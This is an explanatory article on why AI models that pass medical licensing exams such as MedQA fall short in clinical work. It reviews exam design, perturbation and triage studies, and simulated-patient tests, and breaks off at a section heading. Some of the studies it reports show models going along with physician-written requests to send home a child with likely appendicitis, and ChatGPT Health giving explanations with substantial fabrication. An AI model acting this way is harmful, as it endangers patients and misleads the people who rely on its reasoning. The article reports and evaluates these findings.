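# Why AI models that pass medical exams can fall short in clinical work

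## What a licensing exam tests and what clinical work requires

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs trained on vast amounts of text to answer or continue what a user writes. Within a few years, they went from failing written medical licensing exams to answering nearly every question correctly. In many studies, they have done worse when they had to question a patient, work from incomplete information, or advise a person who then made the decision. The size of the gap depends on the model, the task and the way researchers test it, and some tests understate what models can do. The reasons to expect a gap lie in how exam questions are written and what doctors do with patients.

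### How an exam question is built

Doctors in the United States must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) describes its three parts. Students usually take Step 1, on core science such as pathology and physiology, after their preclinical training. Step 2 comes at the end of the medical degree and covers diagnosis and patient management. Residents, who are doctors in postgraduate training, take Step 3, which they must pass before they can practise unsupervised. Candidates must answer roughly 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly to pass.

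The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), one of the organisations behind the examination, publishes a guide for people who write such questions. In the standard form that NBME (2021) recommends, the question opens with a vignette, a short written description of a patient's case. A single closed question follows, and then a list of options with one correct answer and three to seven wrong ones. The vignette runs in a fixed order: age and sex, place of care, symptoms and their duration, medical history, findings on examination, test results. An invented item in this form might read:

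> A 74-year-old woman comes to the office because of a 3-week history of headache over the right temple. She has had pain in the jaw when chewing, and 2 days ago she lost vision in the right eye for 5 minutes. She has hypertension treated with amlodipine. Temperature is 37.4°C, pulse is 82/min, and blood pressure is 138/80 mm Hg. The right temporal artery is thickened and tender. Visual acuity is normal. Erythrocyte sedimentation rate is 92 mm/h. Which of the following is the most appropriate next step in management?
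>
> A. Carbamazepine
> B. High-dose glucocorticoid therapy
> C. Ibuprofen
> D. Sumatriptan
> E. Temporal artery biopsy, with treatment withheld until the result

The answer is B. The woman has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness, so doctors start steroids at once and arrange the biopsy afterwards. Option E is tempting because a biopsy is a standard way to confirm the disease. NBME allows wrong options to be partly right, as long as experts would agree on the best answer.

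The same woman, sitting down in front of a doctor, might say:

> I've had this headache a couple of weeks, maybe longer. It was there at my granddaughter's birthday. I'm sure it's my glasses. I've had them for years, and the other night the television went dim for a bit. My daughter made me come because her father-in-law had a stroke. And while I'm here, I'm nearly out of my blood pressure tablets.

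Her jaw hurts when she eats, but she took that to her dentist and does not mention it. She also does not know that only one eye went dim, because she never thought to cover the other.

The item writer has already done a good deal of medical work in the exam version. The writer has kept the jaw pain and left out the glasses, turned "went dim for a bit" into five minutes of lost vision in one eye, and supplied the results of the artery exam and the blood test. The format requires this. In its guide, NBME tells writers to put every relevant fact in the stem (the vignette and question together) and to check that a well-prepared candidate could answer without seeing the options. Patients in vignettes should ideally tell the truth. NBME also warns against following real cases too closely, since real patients are complicated and often have misleading findings.

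These items still require more than recall. NBME reports a small comparison from past USMLE exams in which candidates saw the same kidney disease in three forms: a bare question, a short vignette and a longer one. Among the top fifth of students, 98% or 99% answered correctly each time. In the bottom fifth, the share fell from 90% to 82% to 66% as the vignette grew, although the diagnosis and the options stayed the same. The exam measures the skill of picking relevant findings out of a paragraph. In some items, candidates must decide what further history to obtain, but they choose from a list and do not have to think of the question themselves. In another variant, the case unfolds over two or three items, and candidates receive the new information regardless of their earlier answers.

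### MedQA and the rise in scores

Most claims that a model has "passed the medical exam" rest on MedQA, a benchmark (a shared set of questions for comparing models). In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected 12,723 English questions from real and mock US board exams that were freely available online, along with larger sets in Chinese. They set aside 1,273 of the English questions for testing and deleted one wrong option at random from every English question, leaving four options. In a sample of 100 English questions, 98 described a patient. The best system they tried answered 36.7% of the English test questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

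MedQA approximates the licensing exam. In a statement on ChatGPT, USMLE (2023) pointed out that the database drew on preparation materials from a third party with no connection to the exam. That matters less than it might seem, at least for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which scored about 87% on official practice material that Nori and colleagues bought from NBME. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored between 54% and 59%. The version of GPT-4 they tested could not see images, but it still correctly answered 70% to 80% of the questions that referred to a picture or graph, partly because the written history often pointed to the answer.

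MedQA scores rose steeply from 2022 to 2024 and then levelled off. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, list 60.2% for OpenAI's Codex in 2022, almost exactly the pass mark, and 86.1% for GPT-4 a year later, just under the 87% they give for human experts. For 2024, *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) lists 96% for a general-purpose language model and 91% for Med-Gemini, a Google system adapted to medicine that could search the web. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's own tests in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus each scored 94.7%, getting about 68 of 1,273 questions wrong. Qwen 3.5 9B, a model small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, scored 91.9%.

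At this level the test no longer separates good models from better ones, so Vals AI has stopped adding new models to its leaderboard, *MedQA* (2026). In the leaderboard's last update, in April 2026, OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, still ranked first with 96.5%, just ahead of GPT 5.4 with 96.1%. Vals AI drew its own sample of 2,000 questions, so the small difference between its figures and those of September means little.

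Models also do well on licensing exams outside the United States. Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, pooled 120 evaluations on ten national exams, published up to June 2025. Thirteen of the 16 models averaged above 60%, with GPT-3.5 at 56.3% and o1 at 95.4%. Models have nearly mastered licensing-style questions, but they score lower on some other written medical tests. Nananukul and Kejriwal's best models scored 83.8% on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian entrance exams, compared with 90% for human experts. The models that Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran in *Medmarks* averaged about 24% on MedXpertQA, a set written to be much harder.

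### The steps of a consultation

The woman with the headache needs several things from her doctor, and the exam item covers only a few of them.

| Step | What the doctor does for her | What the exam item does |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking: questioning a patient to find out symptoms, their course and relevant background | Asks where the pain is, whether chewing hurts, whether one eye or both went dim | Gives the answers, already sorted |
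| Physical examination | Thinks of feeling the temporal arteries, and knows what a diseased one feels like | Gives the finding in words |
| Tests | Orders a blood test and decides whether to wait for it | Gives the result; other items ask which test to order |
| Differential diagnosis: the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings | Weighs arteritis against migraine, glaucoma and a warning of stroke | Leaves it to the candidate, with the options as a guide |
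| Plan | Starts steroids today, arranges the biopsy and an urgent eye examination | Asks for one decision, from a list |
| Explanation | Persuades someone who came about her glasses to take a drug with serious side effects | Leaves it out; a few other items offer a choice of replies |
| Follow-up | Checks that the headache lifts, and thinks again if it does not | Leaves it out |

The plan includes a disposition, which is the level of care chosen, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. If a doctor told this woman to book an eye test for next week, that would be under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the case needs. She could lose the sight in one eye as a result. The most likely cause of such an error is that nobody asked her a necessary question in the first five minutes.

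Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975) measured how much the history contributes to diagnosis in *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*, which followed 80 new patients at a weekly general medical clinic. The clinic doctor noted any diagnosis in the general practitioner's letter, took the history, then wrote down up to three possible diagnoses and scored their confidence in each. The doctor listed and scored possible diagnoses again after the physical examination. Two months later, the researchers looked up the diagnosis that the clinic had finally accepted. The doctor had already reached it from the letter and the history in 66 of the 80 patients. The physical examination helped to make the diagnosis in seven patients, and laboratory tests in another seven.

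The figure has limits because these patients had non-urgent complaints and had already seen a general practitioner. Hampton and colleagues left out 40 people referred for high blood pressure, and they warned against applying the result to emergencies, where physical signs may matter most. They also judged accuracy against the clinic's own diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis that nobody revised would count as a success for the history. Still, *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000) later found a similar result, with the history leading to the diagnosis in 77 of the 98 patients who received one. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* found that examination and tests contributed little to producing correct hypotheses and more to ruling out the alternatives.

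The 1975 study also shows that a written summary by a competent colleague was often not enough to settle the diagnosis. So although a history is made of words, the 66 out of 80 is less encouraging for language models than it might seem. A referral letter is a doctor's summary of a case, similar to a vignette, and in 34 of the 80 patients the clinic doctor arrived at a different diagnosis after talking to the patient. Eleven of those letters had given only a symptom, such as breathlessness or chest pain, and 13 others had given a diagnosis that the clinic doctor came to think was wrong. Some of these changes may reflect the hospital specialist's greater expertise rather than new facts, and the study cannot separate the two.

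The doctors found it harder to predict the management plan than the diagnosis. After taking the history, they correctly predicted how the clinic would manage 60 of the patients, and test results later changed the plan for 14. Eight patients gave histories that left the doctor with almost no idea of the cause, and two months later nobody had found a definite organic disease in five of them. An exam question cannot be left unresolved in this way, because its writer has to guarantee an answer.

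Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) cite Hampton's result in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* to argue that researchers usually start testing a model after someone has already made the clinical problem clear. They call the distance between a patient's vague first words and a usable description of the problem the "preformulation gap". In one of their four cases, all invented and written by physicians, the patient opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". It emerges only later that the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which points to diabetic ketoacidosis, a medical emergency. Four invented cases cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that the writer of an exam vignette has already turned the patient's vague words into a clear problem.

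### What else a doctor must show

No country licenses doctors on multiple-choice exams alone. An American candidate also needs a medical degree, which includes supervised work on hospital wards, and usually at least a year of residency. During those years, senior doctors watch the trainee question patients, miss things and go back for what they missed. The written exams can leave out most of a consultation because other parts of the training cover it. A language model that scores 95% on MedQA has done only the written part.

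Medical schools also watch students directly in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which is a series of timed stations. At many stations, an actor plays a patient from a script. The student has to take the history, examine the patient or explain a treatment while an examiner marks them against a checklist or rating scale. The actor volunteers little, so a student who never asks about chewing won't hear about the jaw pain and will lose the marks for it. An OSCE also tests manner, including whether the student listens and whether the patient could repeat the plan afterwards. The setting is still artificial, because the script has a correct answer and nobody is at risk.

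The USMLE used to include a test of this kind, Step 2 Clinical Skills, which its sponsors suspended in 2020 and ended in 2021. Step 3 still has computer-simulated cases in which the candidate orders tests and treatments as the patient's condition changes. MedQA includes neither type of assessment, so it omits part of the written licensing process and all of the practical one.

### Static tests, interactive tests and real work

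MedQA is a static test. It has a fixed set of questions that each supply all the information needed, and answers are scored against a key. An OSCE is an interactive test, in which the person or model must ask questions or take actions to get the information needed. Researchers build interactive tests for models with a simulated patient, which can be a trained actor or a second language model playing a patient from a script. Warner and colleagues included two multi-turn tests, AgentClinic and MedR-Bench, in their collection of 30 medical benchmarks because these tests involve incomplete information, which they described as closer to realistic use.

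Workflow performance is how well a task is done with real people, records, time limits and consequences. For the woman with the headache, a static test shows whether a model picks option B, and an interactive test shows whether it asks about her jaw. Measuring workflow performance shows whether she gets steroids that day, which also depends on whether she believes the advice and the clinic can see her.

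In practice, a model rarely acts alone. Often it serves as decision support, which is software that advises a clinician who makes the final decision. At other times, a member of the public consults it at home. The useful measure in these cases is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise use. A model can be right far more often than its users and still give little uplift if they leave out facts when describing the problem or ignore its advice.

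Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Critics who doubt that MedQA measures clinical reasoning are questioning its construct validity. Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts later performance in the setting of interest. A narrow test may have low construct validity and still predict performance well if the people who pass it have also learned what it leaves out. Whether exam scores predict doctors' later performance is an empirical question, and the answer may not hold for a language model, which lacks a doctor's years of experience on the wards.

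## Experiments that change the exam question but not the medicine

A doctor who knows that giant cell arteritis needs immediate steroids will know it whether a question offers five options or none. If a model's exam score reflects that kind of knowledge, changing the form of the question should make little difference. Researchers have tested this by keeping the medical content of written cases the same while changing the answer options, the order in which the model receives the facts, the scoring rule or the form of the reply. Scores often changed a lot. Most of the changes lowered them, but a few raised them, so a test's format can also hide what a model can do.

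### Removing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". In the question about the woman with the headache, this edit would remove the steroids and leave carbamazepine, ibuprofen, sumatriptan, and a biopsy with treatment withheld. A candidate who knows the disease should reject all four and choose the new option. A clinician checked the edited questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered the original and edited versions of these 68 questions, with instructions to write out their reasoning first.

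| Model | Original questions correct | Edited questions correct | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (93%) | 57 of 68 (84%) | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (96%) | 54 of 68 (79%) | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 (88%) | 42 of 68 (62%) | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 (93%) | 40 of 68 (59%) | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 (85%) | 33 of 68 (49%) | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 (81%) | 29 of 68 (43%) | 38 |

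These figures come from the article's table. In the text, the researchers give different drops for three models (34 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 37 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 26 for GPT-4o), so the exact losses for those models are uncertain.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. They take the drop to show that models partly match patterns, recognising the answer that usually goes with a familiar vignette. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had the smallest drops, which fits this interpretation because their developers trained them to work through problems at length before answering.

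The edit also changes what the candidate has to do. The candidate now has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong, rather than just pick the best one. Some of those options may be partly right. The biopsy, for example, could seem like the closest option to good care. Human candidates might lose marks in the same way, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any, so nobody can say how much of the drop is specific to language models. The sample is also small. DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 19 points.

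Two of the same researchers later tried a harsher version on newer models. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, deleted the correct option from 250 MedQA questions without replacing it, and mixed these with 250 intact questions. They told the models to pick the best answer or to abstain if no option was appropriate. When a model picked one of the remaining options on an altered question, the researchers counted it as premature closure, the medical term for settling on a diagnosis or plan before there is enough information to support it.

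Gemini 2.5 Pro did this on 55% of the questions with no right answer, GPT-5.4 on 64%, Grok 3 on 75%, DeepSeek R1 on 78% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 81%. The rates were almost the same on AfriMed-QA, a set of questions from African medical schools. When the researchers told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct, the average rate on MedQA fell from about 70% to 48%. Accuracy on the intact questions fell by only about one point for four of the models. Grok 3's rate fell the most, to 29%, but it also declined more questions that it could have answered.

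In the earlier study, only 68 of 100 edited questions passed a clinician's check. Handler and colleagues report no such check, so some of their questions may still have had a defensible answer. A rough calculation suggests that this cannot explain the whole result. Even if 32% of the questions had such an answer and the models always found it, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have picked a wrong option on about a third of the other questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 on about 70%.

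Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1. It chose "None of the other answers" 84% of the time when that option was on the list, but when the correct response was to decline to answer, it did so only 22% of the time. The questions and instructions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model may be able to work out that every option is wrong and still pick one, because multiple-choice questions nearly always require a choice. That would be a problem in a clinic, but a different one from not knowing the medicine.

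Handler and colleagues looked for the same habit in ordinary health questions, using 861 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote the marking criteria for each conversation. In 181 of these, physicians had judged that a good answer required more context, although nothing in the message suggested danger. The models answered without asking for that context in between 73% (GPT-5.4) and 96% (DeepSeek R1) of cases. In another 180 conversations, the missing context might have revealed something urgent, and the models failed to direct the person to appropriate care in only 5% to 36% of cases. They responded much better to signs of danger than to missing information. The woman with the headache could easily pass for a low-risk case, because she talks about her glasses and a television that went dim.

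The low-risk figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers had instructed the models to give "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which discourages questions. They also counted a direct answer as premature even when it was cautious. Grok 3's answer to a patient with hand tremors was marked as a failure, although it listed possible causes, gave interim advice and recommended seeing a doctor. Language models marked the answers. The main judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models being tested, though the second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it well beyond chance.

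The clearest errors came from 191 requests that physicians had written to push models into unsafe answers. The models gave inappropriate guidance 59% to 91% of the time. In one request, a five-year-old had fever and several classic signs of appendicitis, and the user asked for notes sending the child home with oral antibiotics. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused, but Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. In those responses, the model had the knowledge that an exam would test but did not act on it.

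### Releasing the case in stages

An exam vignette supplies the whole case at once. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models on cases that unfold step by step. They used 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each model answered questions on the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the management, in that order, and could see everything that had come before, including its own answers.

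The models did best on the final diagnosis, which all of them got right more than 90% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* (2026). They did worst on the differential diagnosis, where Rao and colleagues report failure rates that often exceeded 80%. Fierce Healthcare wrote that every model failed more than 80% of the time, which is stronger than Rao and colleagues' wording. Rao told Fierce Healthcare that models do well at naming a diagnosis once the data are complete but struggle at the open-ended start of a case.

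The scoring rule accounts for a large part of this contrast. The questions asked for every option that applied, and a response failed unless it included all the correct options and none of the wrong ones. If a differential question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, it will get all eight right only about 17% of the time, a failure rate of 83%. A question with a single correct diagnosis gives a model far fewer chances to make a mistake. In the researchers' regression analysis of accuracy, differential questions scored about 21 points below final-diagnosis questions. That is a real weakness, but the failure rates suggest a gap of 70 points or more, probably because the accuracy measure gives credit for partly correct answers and the failure rate does not.

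Rao and colleagues also introduced a summary score, the area inside the line when a model's accuracy in five domains is plotted on a five-sided chart. Grok 4 had the highest score, at 0.78, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest they cite, at 0.64. Models optimised for reasoning averaged 0.76, against 0.67 for the others. These scores are lower than the models' plain accuracy, which ran from 81% to 90% across the 21 models, because area grows with the square of accuracy. A model that got 88% in every domain would score 0.77.

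The researchers did not turn on optional reasoning settings or web search, so the results understate what some of these models can do in normal use. The cases are also public, so they may have been in the models' training data, which would tend to raise scores.

The most important gap is that no clinicians answered the 29 cases. The study was not designed to compare models with clinicians, but Rao and colleagues write that clinicians leave the diagnosis open and refine their list of possibilities, while models settle too early on one answer. A doctor who had to match the manual's list exactly, with nothing missing or extra, might also fail most of the time.

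Cases presented in stages are still a static test, because the model gets the next set of findings no matter how badly it answered the previous question. Models lose more accuracy when they have to ask for the information themselves.

### Scoring the whole case

An exam score is the share of questions answered correctly, but a patient needs every step of their care to go well. The woman with the headache gains little from a correct diagnosis if the doctor then chooses the wrong drug. Suppose her case consists of five linked questions and a model answers each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all five right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a model with a score of 90% would make at least one mistake in about four cases out of ten.

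Scores fall quickly when a model must answer every question in a case correctly. The best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests scored 94.7% on MedQA. At that accuracy, a model would get 76% of five-question cases fully right. To get 90% of them fully right, it would need to answer almost 98% of single questions correctly.

The assumption that errors are independent may not hold in practice. A model that answered 90% of questions correctly would get 90% of the cases fully right if all its mistakes fell in the same few difficult cases, but only 50% if no case contained more than one mistake.

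Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, measured where four models fell between these extremes. They used 189 cases from the Chinese national licensing exam, each with two to four questions about the same patient, 473 questions in total. They counted a case as correct only if the model answered every question in it correctly. They also calculated how many cases each model would have got right if its errors had been independent.

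| Model | Questions correct | Whole cases correct | Whole cases expected if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The results are close to what multiplying the accuracies on single questions would predict, with no sign that linking the questions makes them harder. Cha and colleagues conclude that tests of single questions overestimate clinical ability and that models have trouble with complete cases, but the score of a student who answered 90% of the questions correctly would fall about as much under the same rule.

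The design could not have detected an extra difficulty anyway, because the researchers put every question to the model in a new conversation. When the model answered a question about treatment, it had no access to its earlier diagnosis. In a continuous case, one early mistake could make every later answer wrong, but a later test result might reveal the mistake and let the model correct it. Whole-case scoring also treats all errors alike, although some would harm a patient and others would hardly matter.

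The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025. Within the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy on single questions rose from 74% for the smallest version to 90% for the largest, and the share of cases with every question correct rose from 48% to 76%. Better models make fewer mistakes per question, but their chance of making at least one mistake in a case still grows with the number of steps.

### ChatGPT Health and the choice of a letter

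OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions from the public, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a remark played the problem down (such as a friend's reassurance) or up, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care.

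Three physicians set the correct disposition for each vignette: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department. Half the vignettes had one correct letter, and the rest had two acceptable neighbouring letters.

ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale, getting 93% of B cases and 77% of C cases right. It gave overly urgent advice to 65% of the people who could have stayed at home, but sent none of them to an emergency department. It under-triaged 52% of emergencies, the finding that drew the most attention, by telling people who needed an emergency department to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

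That figure stands for 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 came from four vignettes about two conditions. One was a worsening asthma attack, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis. The article's supplementary tables break the number down:

| Emergency vignette | Responses that under-triaged it |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
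| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The patient was a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours and used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, his blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign that his breathing was failing. ChatGPT Health identified this sign in one response but then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for such a patient.

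The researchers later added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both rates depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. The results suggest that it recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs but did worse when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress.

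Some details that should not have mattered changed the responses. In the borderline vignettes, the advice shifted in 13% of responses with the added remarks, compared with 3% without them, although nearly all the shifted advice was still acceptable. More troublingly, when a patient described suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses. When the same case included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide, it displayed the banner in none of the 16 responses. In further scenarios of this kind, the banner appeared inconsistently, and its appearance did not correspond to how serious the situation was. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

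The prompt was unlike most messages people send to a chatbot. It told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain itself in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question. The researchers did not test other wordings.

The article's *Peer Review File* shows that reviewers raised this before publication. One wrote that the prompts did not resemble what a real patient would type, and suggested letting the model reply freely and then sorting its replies into the four categories. The same reviewer worried that a major claim rested on only four emergency vignettes. After the researchers added the textbook emergencies, this reviewer thought ChatGPT Health performed better than the researchers had first presented it. The reviewer also pointed out that most of the 16 variations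 barely affected the output, so "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". Another reviewer objected that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled real messages from the public.

Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had chosen the letters deliberately, so that other people could reproduce the scoring without interpreting free text. They listed as a limitation that the format might suppress the hedged advice a chatbot would normally give. They also conceded that four vignettes gave an imprecise rate, but maintained that the failures themselves were unambiguous. Their main defence was that real users leave things out, so a tidy vignette is an easy case and the model was unlikely to perform better in real use. This argument holds only if the answer format did little to lower the model's performance.

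### Testing the format itself

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined that assumption in two experiments, reported in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They tested general-purpose models rather than ChatGPT Health, so they could not show how that product would have responded to a different prompt.

The researchers first used 17 scenarios that they had generated with language models under one researcher's clinical direction. Five models received the scenarios with exam-style instructions based on the original prompt, and then as plain patient messages with no restrictions on the reply. Overall accuracy rose from 63.6% with the exam-style instructions to 70.1% with the plain messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained almost 15 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell slightly.

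The effect was much larger when the researchers took one version of the asthma case and changed only the form of the answer, testing each model 25 times in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words, so the letter format had hidden a judgement they were able to make. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats. In smaller runs, the word limit and the ban on clarifying questions made little difference.

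That result came from one wording of the asthma case. When the researchers rewrote it as a realistic patient message, letting the models answer freely did not always help. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in only 2 of 5 replies, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 of 5. This helps explain why the gain across all 17 scenarios was so modest.

The researchers then ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, and this time free replies did slightly worse than the original prompt.

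| Format | Overall accuracy | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, free reply | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, reply as a letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The patient's message is identical in the last two rows, yet the under-triage rate is more than twice as high when the model replies in prose. Most of this difference seems to come from converting prose into letters. Every free reply that counted as under-triage had advised the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no letter between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", and the scorers put these replies under C. In 60% of them, the model also asked the patient to check something and told them to seek more urgent care depending on the result. This may be good advice or a dangerous delay, depending on whether the patient checks and what they find, which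 a test with a single message can't show.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 52% figure does not hold steady across models and that much of it depends on the output format. The top row of the table complicates the second claim. With the original prompt and the same four vignettes, six other models under-triaged 17% of the time, about a third of the rate Ramaswamy and colleagues found. Both tests forced the models to answer with a letter, so that requirement cannot explain the difference. The difference more likely comes from ChatGPT Health itself, which Ramaswamy and colleagues say was running on a small model, GPT-5 mini, when they tested it in January 2026. The forced letter may still have made its advice look worse than it was, but only a test of the product with free replies could settle that.

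Other tests also point to a mixture of real errors and sensitivity to format. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health. It was the most accurate of the systems they evaluated, at 84.6%, but 69.2% of its explanations contained substantial fabrication. They also found that a more structured prompt reduced the accuracy of a small DeepSeek model by 20.5% and raised that of a small Mistral model by 15.4%, so no single format produces the best results from every model.

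Newer models still under-triage some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) covers answers to questions about breathing problems, including 50 high-risk responses from each of three models. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of these responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

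## Experiments with simulated patients

Since 2024, researchers have built many interactive tests, usually with a second language model playing the patient. General-purpose models have mostly diagnosed less accurately in these conversations than when given a complete written case. Google's AMIE, which was trained for medical conversation, has matched or beaten doctors in consultations with actors playing patients, so the weakness does not affect every system built on a language model.

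### How an interactive test works

Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) describe a typical design in *Hx2Dx*. They took 1,000 case reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 1992 and 2026 and split each into the final diagnosis, the results of every examination and test, and a script containing only what the patient could have told a doctor. The model under test plays the doctor and starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for coming. On each turn, it can question the patient, request an examination or test, or give a diagnosis, which ends the case. After 50 turns, it must give a diagnosis.

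Language models also run the rest of the test. One plays the patient and answers from the script, briefly and in everyday language. If it gave half the script in reply to "What brings you in?", the model being tested would get that information without having to ask for it, as in a static test. Another model looks up each requested result and returns it as the report gave it, or replies that it is unavailable. A scorer compares the final diagnosis with the hidden one and marks it correct, partly correct or wrong.

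Real patients can be easier or harder than simulated ones. The woman with the headache volunteers plenty, but most of it is about her glasses and her family. A scripted patient stays on the subject and rarely misleads anyone. When researchers compared simulated users with members of the public, results with the simulated users did not predict how the real people fared.

Three projects from 2024 and 2025 established the format. MediQ gave models an incomplete description of a patient and let them ask for more before answering. Its main finding, according to *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026), was that prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses less accurate. CRAFT-MD compared diagnoses reached in conversation with diagnoses made from the matching vignettes. AgentClinic added medical images and tests that the model could order. Models that excelled on MedQA did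 poorly in it, according to *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026). The models in these three projects are now old, but larger tests in 2026 have found the same kind of drop in performance in newer ones.

### What one question can change

A calculation shows why the choice of question matters. Suppose 1,000 patients all give the same opening account as the woman with the headache. Of these, 100 have giant cell arteritis, 400 have migraine and 500 have something else. Chewing hurts in 40% of the patients with arteritis and in 5% of the others. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

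Before the doctor asks about chewing, the chance of arteritis is 10% and the chance of migraine is 40%. If the doctor asks all 1,000 patients, 40 of the 100 with arteritis will say yes, along with 45 of the other 900. Arteritis is then the leading diagnosis among the 85 patients who say yes, accounting for 40 of them (47%), while migraine accounts for 20 (24%).

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

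odds after a yes = odds before × (share saying yes with the disease ÷ share saying yes without it)

= 1/9 × (0.40 ÷ 0.05) = 8/9

Odds of 8 to 9 equal a probability of 47%. If the patient says no, the chance of arteritis falls to about 7%. If the doctor never asks, it stays at 10%, and the doctor may send the patient home with migraine tablets.

The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much a yes changes the odds of arteritis. Suppose the doctor asks whether she has been tired, and half of the patients in every group have been. The ratio is then 1, and the chance of arteritis is still 10% after she answers. A model can use all its turns on questions like this and gain almost no useful information, so the number of questions is a poor guide to how well it takes a history.

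### Reading a case and asking for it

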